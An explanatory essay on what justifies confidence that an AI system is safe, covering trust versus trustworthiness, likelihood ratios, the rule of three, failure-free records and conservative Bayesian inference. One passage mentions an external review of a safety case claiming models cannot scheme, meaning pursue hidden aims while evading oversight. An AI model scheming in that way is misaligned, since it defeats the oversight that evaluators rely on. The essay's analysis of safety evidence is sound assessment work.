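# What justifies confidence in an AI system

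## What makes confidence justified

People who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to judge whether a system is safe or reliable enough to use, often before anyone has seen it fail. They draw on tests, red teaming (attempts to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses), records of earlier use, audits and expert opinion. Such evidence rarely proves that a system is safe, but it can justify some degree of confidence. How much it justifies is a question for statistics, software engineering and epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief.

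Suppose two developers, Anna and Ben, each report "no serious failures found" for a new model. Anna spent weeks on a test that finds serious faults about nine times in ten when they are present. She knows this because she first tried the test on models in which colleagues had planted such faults. Ben ran a few hundred ordinary prompts, which would find the same faults perhaps one time in twenty. Both reports are true and assert the same confidence, and Anna and Ben may feel equally sure of their models, but only Anna's confidence has much justification.

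Even if Ben's model has no serious faults, he is just lucky, and his confidence still lacks support. In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, the software researcher Daniel Jackson (2009) compares such cases to a download from an unknown website, which nobody should call safe just because it happens to contain no virus.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Much public discussion of this subject is about trust. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) separates trustworthiness, a property of the AI system, from trust, an attitude that users grant or withhold. Either can exist without the other, so a campaign to raise trust may do harm if the system does not deserve it. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says that the general aim of having more trust is misconceived.

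*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2021) makes the distinction more precise. It defines trusting a system as believing that it will keep to some "contract" and accepting the risk that it will not. The contract is whatever behaviour the person is counting on, such as correct diagnoses or equal treatment of people of different races. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, which means that a change in the system's real ability would change how much people trust it.

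Their example is a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together, since a large budget pays for both. But she would still trust the model if someone ruined its predictions and left the interface unchanged, so her trust is unwarranted, even if the model is excellent and never fails her. The definition also suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, secretly make the model worse or replace it with one that is always right, and then measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

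Most people cannot inspect a model's reasoning, so they judge it by its behaviour in tests. Jacovi and colleagues call this kind of trust "in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme". Anna's confidence passes their check because her test would probably have found a serious fault, and she would then have lost confidence. Ben, by contrast, would most likely have written the same report about a faulty model.

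### Claims, and the confidence placed in them

A claim here means an exact statement about a system. "The system is safe" is too loose to be confident in. Evidence is what people have observed or worked out that bears on the claim, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a committee of the US National Research Council wrote that a usable claim needs to state the property the system should have, the assumptions about its surroundings, and the level of dependability, preferably as a number.

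The conditions matter because a system can be dependable in one setting and dangerous in another. The National Research Council gives the example of a collision-avoidance device that may work for any two aircraft approaching each other below the speed of sound, but fail at twice that speed because its alerts come too late, or fail when a third aircraft is involved. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was dependable until engineers reused it on Ariane 5, where the old assumptions about its surroundings no longer held and the system failed catastrophically. AI developers make claims both with and without stated limits. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is safe from claims that it is safe only within stated constraints. The first kind sounds stronger but is harder to support because it covers every possible use.

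A claim can also be exact but about the wrong thing. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy wind and slid on the wet runway for nine seconds before its reverse thrust came on. The software was meant to block reverse thrust in the air, and its designers had used compression of the landing gear as the sign that the aircraft was on the ground. The software met its specification, but the aircraft overran the runway and hit an embankment, and one of the pilots died.

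The National Research Council uses a railway signal to illustrate why a claim of reliability needs a number. Passengers might tolerate a wrong "stop" once in 10,000 hours, since it only causes delay, but a wrong "go" only once in 100 million hours. The word "reliable" could describe either rate, though they differ by a factor of 10,000. With a number, people can also work out what evidence the claim would need. The US Federal Aviation Administration once specified no more than three seconds of downtime a year for an air-traffic system. According to Jackson, just collecting the data to support that figure would have taken ten years, and the agency later relaxed it to five minutes.

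Even a well-made claim may be false, and an assessor can rarely rule that out. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues refer to "the inevitability of uncertainty" in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. So a claim always needs a stated level of confidence, meaning someone's degree of belief that it is true. For example, an assessor might be 95% confident in the claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. (Classical statistics uses "confidence" differently, to mean how often a procedure would give a correct answer over many repetitions.)

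Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out how the two figures interact. Say that an assessor has a doubt of *x* about the claim that a system's failure rate is below *y*. If the claim is true, the chance of failure on the next use is at most *y*. If it is false, the assessor has set no limit on how bad the system may be, and the most cautious assumption is that it fails every time. The chance of failure on the next use is then at most

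(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

The formula leaves little room for doubt. To keep the chance of failure below one in 1,000 by claiming a rate of one in 10,000, an assessor must be 99.91% confident in that claim. An assessor who is 95% confident in a failure rate of one in a million is left with a chance of failure of about one in twenty, nearly all of it from the 5% doubt.

The assumption of certain failure is harsh, and Bloomfield and colleagues note that an assessor might instead be sure that the true failure rate is at most 100 times the claimed one. Then about 91% confidence in the one-in-10,000 claim would be enough, though the assessor would have to defend the factor of 100, which is harder. Their small experiment suggests that the problem exists even without worst-case assumptions. They asked twelve experts to judge a safety system. Three had grave doubts and gave it a very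 high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it failed less than once in 100 demands, yet the average failure rate implied by their judgements was about one in 100, because they put the rest of their belief on much higher rates.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

How far should a test result move someone's confidence? Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the answer. It is easiest to use in terms of odds. If the probability that a system is unsafe is 20%, the odds that it is unsafe are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. These are the prior odds, the odds before the observation. The posterior odds, those after it, are

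posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the system is unsafe, divided by the probability of the same observation if the system is safe. An observation with a ratio above 1 is evidence that the system is unsafe, and one with a ratio below 1 is evidence that it is safe. If the ratio is exactly 1, the observation is not evidence either way.

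Here, a model is "unsafe" if it has a serious fault of the kind Anna and Ben were looking for. Suppose the prior odds that each model is unsafe are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and that a model without the fault always passes. A faulty model would pass Anna's test 10% of the time, so her likelihood ratio is 0.10 and the odds fall to 1 to 40. The probability that her model is unsafe drops to about 2.4%. A faulty model would pass Ben's test 95% of the time, so his likelihood ratio is 0.95 and the probability that his model is unsafe drops to about 19%.

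Real cases seldom have such clean figures. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its models lack the abilities needed to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while evading oversight. The reviewers recommend weighing evidence using likelihood ratios where time permits, but they gave no point figures for the ratios in their main text. This was because the probabilities were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were over whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use. Leaving the figures out seems right, since a ratio of 0.10 is only as reliable as the grounds for the 10% estimate behind it.

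The rule is still useful with rough figures, because it makes assessors ask how often an unsafe system would have produced the same result. They can ask this in advance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that laboratories work out what claims an evaluation could support before they run it, while they can still change the design, and that they report every result alongside the claim it supports.

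### When finding nothing is evidence

There is an old saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The odds form shows when it is right. Write *c* for the catch rate, the probability that a test finds a fault that is present, and *f* for the probability that the test raises a false alarm on a safe system. A clean result, one in which the test found no failure, has the likelihood ratio

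(1 − *c*) / (1 − *f*).

This is below 1 whenever *c* is greater than *f*. So a clean result is some evidence of safety if the test is more likely to raise an alarm about an unsafe system than about a safe one. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on how close *c* is to 1. The philosopher Christopher Stephens (2011) reaches the same condition in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, using the example of a bear. If a bear outside a cabin would probably leave tracks in the snow, a search that finds no tracks is evidence that no bear came.

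In one of his exceptions, someone never looks for tracks. They will see none whether or not a bear has come, so *c* and *f* are both zero, the ratio is 1, and the absence of tracks isn't evidence either way. The same is true if a friend in the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks. The search is as thorough as before, but anyone who knows about the friend can no longer treat clean snow as evidence that no bear came.

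A test catches a fault in an AI system only if the fault produces a failure during the test and somebody notices the failure. If a test provokes a failure in 90% of faulty models but the people or programs that grade the answers recognise only half of those failures, the catch rate is 45%. Anna's likelihood ratio would then be 0.55, and the probability that her model is unsafe would be about 12%, five times the earlier figure. A lack of observed failures is evidence of safety only to the extent that a failure would have been noticed. The same condition applies to a long period of use without observed failures, although how much confidence that can support is a separate calculation.

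Matthew Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that the probabilistic view cannot make sense of the study of the deep past, where researchers treat missing evidence as meaningful even though they had little hope of finding any. He argues that they are right to do so because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. This is a good reason to keep working on a question but a much weaker reason to release a product. The likelihood ratio seems the better guide for a release decision, because finding nothing should change confidence only a little when nobody expected to find much.

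### Philosophical accounts of justification

People can use Bayes' rule to revise a belief, given the probabilities they start with, but the rule does not establish what justifies those probabilities. Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified, and three of their accounts are relevant to Anna and Ben.

On one account, a belief is justified only if the person has good reasons for it that she could give if asked. An example from Laurence BonJour, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), shows why this account is appealing. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence of his power. One day he finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. To BonJour and many others, he does not seem justified. A developer whose test happens to be excellent, but who has never measured its catch rate, is in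 much the same position, and a regulator could not tell her apart from Ben. The account faces what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* calls the regress problem, because each reason seems to need another to support it. Anna relies on her test because it found planted faults. She then needs a reason to think that planted faults resemble real ones, and a reason for that reason.

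Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, instead holds that a belief is justified if the method that produced it mostly leads to true beliefs. This ties justification to truth, so wishful thinking does not justify a belief, however eloquently someone defends it. But one can describe any method in many ways, and each description may have a different reliability. Anna's method could be described as testing, or as three weeks of testing by these people on a model of this size. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and assessors meet it whenever they apply a catch rate from one set of models to another.

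A third approach requires that every objection to the belief be defeated. In John Pollock's strict version, which an appendix in the Gifford Lectures archive discusses, a person is objectively justified if she has an argument that remains undefeated "relative to the set of all truths". This approach has the strength of accounting for facts the believer has missed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes a driver, Henry, who sees a barn and believes that it is one. He is right, but nearly everything else in the district that looks like a barn is a papier-mâché front. Henry's belief is reasonable, but he does not know that he is looking at a barn, and learning about the fronts would undo his reasons.

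The weakness is that some true facts are misleading. Suppose a witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. It is also true that Tom's mother has told people he was abroad and his twin brother was in the library, but she is a compulsive liar and there is no twin. The fact that she said this looks like a serious objection to the witness's belief, and only further facts show that it is not. Engineers have borrowed the word "defeater" for such objections. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make "indefeasible confidence" their goal in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, though nobody can check every truth before a product launch.

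In *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, Hamid Vahid (2017) considers pluralism about justification viable because defenders of the rival accounts have all had to compromise. An assessor of AI systems does not have to choose one account either, and can reasonably want a developer to have a reliable test, to be able to say why she thinks it reliable, and to have looked for objections.

It matters how a developer checks her test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge reads. She repeatedly notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and concludes that the gauge is accurate without ever measuring the fuel another way. Some philosophers see the fault as a "No Lose Investigation", one that could never count against the hypothesis. A developer makes the same mistake if she checks an automated grader against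 labels that the same grader produced. The agreement will be perfect whether or not the grader misses failures, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

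## What a failure-free record shows

A failure-free record is a period of use or testing in which nobody observed a failure. It can make high failure rates implausible, but it cannot show that a system never fails, because a system that fails rarely can easily go a while without a failure. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing on every use, independently of its other uses. The chance that it gets through *n* uses without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the system has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 uses without a failure, and about a 5% chance of getting through 300.

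To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* failure-free uses. This is confidence in the classical sense, meaning that if the true rate were higher, a clean record of this length would occur less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death, and advised using it only when *n* is above 30. The rule is a close approximation. To limit the failure rate to 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, the rule requires 300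 clean prompts, and the exact figure in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* is 299.

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate and a poor estimate of it. When a side effect appears only after a drug is on sale, drug regulators have companies use 3/*n* to classify how common it is. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can make some side effects look more frequent than they are.

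For a chatbot with a million uses a day, the rule gives these limits:

| Failure-free uses | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3 a day |
| 1.1 billion | 1 in 365 million | 1 a year |

The last row would take three years of use without a failure. For any target, the failure-free period must be three times as long as the average time allowed between failures. To show that a system fails at most once a century on average, for example, a developer would need three centuries of use without a failure.

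Ben's few hundred prompts look like weak evidence for the same reason. If he ran 300 of them, he would miss a fault that occurs about once in 5,800 prompts 95% of the time. At a million uses a day, that fault would cause about 170 failures daily.

### The odds of lasting as long again

The rule of three gives an upper bound on a failure rate, but people often want to know how likely a system is to keep working. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses Bayes' rule to calculate that probability. The paper is concerned with requirements such as the one for civil aircraft, which allows less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, according to an estimate the paper cites, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has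 many critical systems.

Say that a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. If its failure rate is *r* per hour and stays constant, it has a chance of exp(−*rt*) of surviving any period of *t* hours. The assessor does not know *r*, and Littlewood and Strigini represent someone with no prior knowledge by treating all values of *r* as equally plausible at the start. Bayes' rule then weights each value by how well it predicts the clean record, exp(−*rt*₀). After scaling, the assessor's belief about *r* has the density *t*₀ exp(−*rt*₀). Averaging the chance of survival over this belief, for *r* from zero to infinity, gives

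∫ exp(−*rt*) *t*₀ exp(−*rt*₀) d*r* = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has an even chance of running for another *t*₀ hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, for example, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 but only about a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. An assessor who wants even odds that a system will last another billion hours must first watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

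The same calculation gives a 5% probability that the failure rate is above 3/*t*₀, so the rule of three also holds for this assessor's degree of belief.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that their way of representing complete ignorance is "rather unrealistic", and they chose it partly because another common one gives no usable prediction when there are no failures. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that different priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice. For example, an assessor who gives each failure rate *r* a starting weight of 1/√*r* would put the even-odds point at three times the length of the record. But a factor of three hardly matters when the record is a million times too short. Strong prior knowledge could matter more, if the assessor had evidence for it.

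### Diminishing returns from debugging

Developers do not usually watch a program passively. They test it until it fails, repair the fault and start again, so one might hope to reach very high reliability by debugging for long enough. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command-and-control system, where a statistical model estimated the mean time to the next failure as the work went on:

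| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Total test time rose almost twelvefold, while the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. These figures come from one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini report consistently seeing the same pattern in their work.

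Some faults cause failures much more often than others. Developers tend to find and repair the frequent ones first. The faults that remain take longer to find, and removing each one improves the program less. In a study of nine large IBM software products, E. N. Adams found that about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calculates that removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A developer who reports fixing 100 bugs has therefore said little about how reliable the product is.

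A repair can also introduce a new fault. Most models of debugging assume that this doesn't happen or that it averages out, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody can ignore the risk in safety-critical software, because there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. After such a fix, a program that failed once in 1,000 hours might fail once in ten. They argue that the only way to become confident that a fix has added no new fault is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. So even if the last repair before release is sensible, the testing done before it then justifies much less confidence in the program.

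### Failures too rare to test for

At about the same time, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could never establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

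The first shortcut Butler and Finelli consider is to extrapolate from debugging. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to below 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But engineers need evidence that the failures are independent, and a record with no joint failures can mislead them. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failures.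 Engineers who took this as proof of independence would expect about three joint failures in 100 million hours, but the true rate is more than 300 times higher. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

The argument is weaker for systems that receive few inputs. Only the number of inputs tested counts, so if a system receives one input a month and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Butler and Finelli exclude this case because a flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second. A chatbot is easier to test than an aircraft in this respect because its developer can run many conversations at once, though its users can also hold many conversations at once.

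The best-known calculation of this kind, in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, concerns self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock start from the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Using the exact form of the rule of three, they find that self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so the same fleet could show that its rate of reported injuries is no higher in about two months, and its rate of reported crashes in about one, provided that none occurred.

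Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, and cars would need to be about 28 times safer than human drivers to have a 90% chance. Kalra and Paddock expect real fleets to have some fatal crashes, so they also calculate that detecting a 20% improvement on human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet.

The number of years needed depends on the size of the fleet, and Kalra and Paddock assumed only 100 cars. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, calls this kind of figure "just silly". He points out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years and 275 million in less than six months. But a fleet of that size would probably consist of cars that customers had already bought, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what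 developers could show before putting cars on sale.

### What the calculations assume

These calculations assume that somebody notices every failure, that trials are independent and representative of later use, that the failure rate is constant, and that the system does not change. Lorenzo Strigini grants in his exchange with Jones that the system or its use normally does change. He still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that would lack support even under ideal conditions is clearly overoptimistic.

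Unnoticed failures always make a system look safer than it is. If observers notice only a fraction *d* of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*dn*). Suppose a chatbot has a million uses without a reported failure, but users report only one failure in 100. The bound is then 300 in a million instead of 3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that when a study reports no serious side effects, medical reviewers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. False alarms can make a system look less safe than it is by adding a failure to a record that was really clean.

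Sometimes it is hard to tell whether a failure occurred. If a safety monitor makes a self-driving car brake and nobody is hurt, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. They also find that records which count failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to be cautious.

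Dependence between trials also usually makes assessors too confident. If one success makes the next more likely, as when a tester tries many similar prompts, 1,000 successes provide less information than they appear to. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that in the worst case even a slight correlation can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic. The size of the error depends on how reliable the software really is, the order of its successes and failures, and the form of the dependence, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). Dependence can occasionally make the rule of three slightly too cautious instead, as when testers deliberately spread their trials over the different kinds of request in proportion to real use.

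Repeating a prompt is also no substitute for trying new ones. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a test that put each prompt to several language models three times, at the setting that makes their answers least random. For several models, most prompts produced no failures, but the paper cautions that this does not measure reliability under sustained use. Even if the three answers were independent, they would only show with 95% confidence that the model fails on that prompt less than 63% of the time. (With so few trials, the rule of three breaks down, and this figure comes from the exact formula.)

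Trials that are easier than real use can make an assessor too confident. Harder trials can make her too cautious, as long as they include the kinds of request that cause trouble in real use. A system may not even have a single failure rate. Zhao notes that two people can run the same program and experience different failure rates because one of them more often enters the inputs that trigger a fault.

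A failure rate estimated from the past record will also be too low if the rate later rises, perhaps because attackers learn which prompts work, and too high if it falls. Butler and Finelli add that if the rate varied during a flight, engineers would need even more testing to estimate it separately for each stage.

When the system changes, the old record may again understate or overstate the new version's reliability, and there is no limit to how far it may overstate it. The international safety standard IEC 61508 gives guidance for software that is "proven in use". *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that nearly 500,000 failure-free hours could support a claim of 100,000 hours between failures with 99% confidence, but only if the version and the conditions of use stay exactly the same and somebody detects every failure. Assessors cannot relax these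 conditions a little and accept slightly less confidence, because a small difference in the input or the code can completely change what software does. This seems a good reason to treat a failure-free record as evidence about one version in one setting, unless the developer has a separate argument for extending it.

### Whether probabilities apply to design faults

Some engineers object to the whole approach. A bearing wears out at an unpredictable time, but a software fault is a design mistake that is there from the start. Given the same input in the same state, an ordinary program will either always fail or never fail. These engineers therefore question what it could mean to say that such a program has a failure rate of one in a million.

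Butler and Finelli accept that software is "either correct or incorrect" in this sense. But its inputs arrive unpredictably, so its failures are unpredictable too. Zhao adds that the assessor is also uncertain which inputs trigger failures. The objection is weaker still for language models, because their word choice is usually partly random. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes tests in which a small Google model was given each prompt 100 times. With the prompt and settings unchanged, the model sometimes gave unsafe answers and sometimes did not.

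Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the controversy about 20 years after writing their 1993 paper. They describe practitioners, including some they respect, who consider it infeasible to put probabilities on design faults and think that demanding such figures wastes resources and tempts people to delude themselves. Others had used the 1993 argument to defend existing aviation practice, saying it was right to certify software without demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours because nobody could demonstrate it.

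Littlewood and Strigini reply that the two groups disagree about which practices would give better assurance that accidents will be rare, and that nobody can settle this without reasoning about probabilities. If the calculation then shows few grounds for confidence before a system enters use, they consider this "a benefit, not a defect". The reply is a convincing defence of probability, but the worry about self-delusion remains, because a figure of one in a million looks equally precise whether or not anyone has checked the assumptions behind it.

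Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate. Many people had cited their 1993 paper for the view that assessors can never support a claim better than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The paper does mention one in 10,000, but as a guideline of the British nuclear industry. They say they meant to show how much evidence a given claim needs at a given level of confidence, so that readers could judge whether they could afford to gather it. The answer differs between a nuclear protection system with a few lines of code and a vast air-traffic network, and they call it "absurd" to apply the same limits to all systems.

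The limits also change as technology improves. By 2011, faster computers had made it feasible to simulate far more testing than in 1993. The main doubts then shifted to the test harness, which is the software that runs the tests, and the oracle, which decides whether each result is a failure. If a developer simulates a billion conversations and a grading program finds no failures, the rule of three limits only the rate of failures that the program can detect.

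## What earlier knowledge adds to a short record

An assessor usually knows more about a system than its failure-free record. She may know who built it, how they checked it and how well their earlier products worked. She can use Bayes' rule to combine this knowledge with the record. The more demanding the claim, the more she has to rely on what she knew beforehand.

Littlewood and Strigini describe an assessor who can test a program for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance that it will then run for a million hours without failing. She essentially has to believe this before the test begins, because the test hardly separates excellent programs from mediocre ones. A program that fails once in a million hours on average has a 99.9% chance of passing, and one that fails once in 100,000 hours has a 99% chance. If she counts the first program as safe and the second as unsafe, a pass has a likelihood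 ratio of 0.99, which makes it weaker evidence than Ben's few hundred prompts.

### What could justify a strong belief

Engineers in older fields often have good reasons to trust a design before anyone uses it. They can follow a well-tested theory, design a structure for a heavier load than it will ever carry, debug a prototype, and depart only slightly from designs that already work. Littlewood and Strigini argue that these reasons apply only partly to software. Software has no clear equivalent of designing for a heavier load, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than too much of any one stress.

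A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification seems more promising, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. For example, the software on the Airbus that overran the runway at Warsaw met its specification. A less serious problem is that proofs can contain mistakes, though Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to make these much rarer.

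Bishop and colleagues describe how experts struggled with such evidence when Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The plant's safety case required its protection software to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The experts could not agree that careful development, testing and code analysis justified enough confidence in that figure. A review then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, and the regulators accepted this. Extensive realistic testing supported the weaker figure, but only after the reactor had its licence. Nobody had put a number on how confident they were, or needed to be, in either claim.

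### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor needs a complete prior to use Bayes' rule in full, which means giving a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people can do this. Weather forecasters and bookmakers learn to judge probabilities well because they soon find out whether they were right, whereas a software assessor sees few products and may never learn their true failure rates. Many assessors therefore choose a prior that is mathematically convenient. When a record contains no failures, the shape of that prior can largely determine the result.

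Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by using only the beliefs an assessor can defend. Suppose she is 90% confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and can defend only that belief. Infinitely many priors fit it, because it doesn't specify how the 90% is spread below that rate or how the other 10% is spread above it. She wants to claim that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. The method finds the prior that fits her belief but leaves her least confident in this claim after a record with no failures.

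Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove that this least favourable prior puts all the belief on just two failure rates. The 90% goes on exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst rate that her belief allows, because a lower rate would make the clean record more likely. The 10% goes on 1 in 1,000, or just above it, where the claim is only just false, because testing would soon expose a much worse system but takes a long time to rule out one that barely misses the target.

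If she is confident to degree *θ* that the failure rate is at most *ε*, her confidence that it is below *p*, after *n* uses without a failure, is at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

In the example, the odds that the claim is false start at 1 to 9. For 95% confidence they must fall to 1 to 19, which requires a likelihood ratio of 9/19, or about 0.47. Each clean use multiplies the odds by 0.999/0.9999, so she needs about 830 clean uses, compared with 2,995 under the classical bound.

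A system that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass the classical test only 5% of the time, whatever anyone believed beforehand, but it would pass the 830-use test 44% of the time. The shorter test is enough only for someone who already had strong grounds for confidence, and it only halves her doubt, from 10% to 5%. Someone who could defend only 10% confidence at the start would need about 5,700 clean uses, nearly twice the classical number.

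Her stated belief also means that no record, however long, can support a claim better than 1 in 10,000, because she has given no reason to favour any lower rate. Bishop and colleagues think most experts would find this too cautious after a very long clean record. An expert who does can add another belief, such as a probability that the system has no faults, but she then has to defend that too.

A short record is most useful for reducing the doubt that a system may fail very often. If an assessor is 99% confident before any testing that a system fails less than once in 2,000 uses, the worst-case chance of failure on the next use is about 1 in 95, because the remaining 1% could be the chance that the system always fails. One clean use rules that out, and Bishop and colleagues calculate that 50 clean uses bring the worst case down to about 1 in 1,750.

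The most pessimistic prior is not always the most cautious. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) consider an assessor who assumes that software either has no faults or fails every time. A single success would convince her that the software had no faults, even though her assumption sounds harsh. The most cautious prior also depends on the claim, so a prior chosen to be cautious about a failure rate may be too optimistic about the chance of getting through the next 1,000 uses without a failure.

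Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that a convenient prior can hide strong assumptions. An assessor who treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99% sure that the software will handle the next 46. When they kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rate, and assumed the worst case within each range, the requirement rose to 46,861. The full prior had reduced the required testing by about nine-tenths because of details of the curve that the assessor had probably never thought about.

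Zhao and colleagues apply the method to Kalra and Paddock's question about self-driving cars. With 90% prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, it takes 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The method requires much more driving once people have died. After 43 deaths, it would take about 79 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, compared with 6.4 billion under a prior that treats all rates as equally likely.

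### Software that may have no faults

Regulators approve an airliner's software after perhaps 1,000 test flights. By 2014 the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights. An assessor with no prior knowledge who saw 1,000 flights without a failure would give the software about one chance in 62,000 of completing 62 million without one, so the reason to trust it is not obvious.

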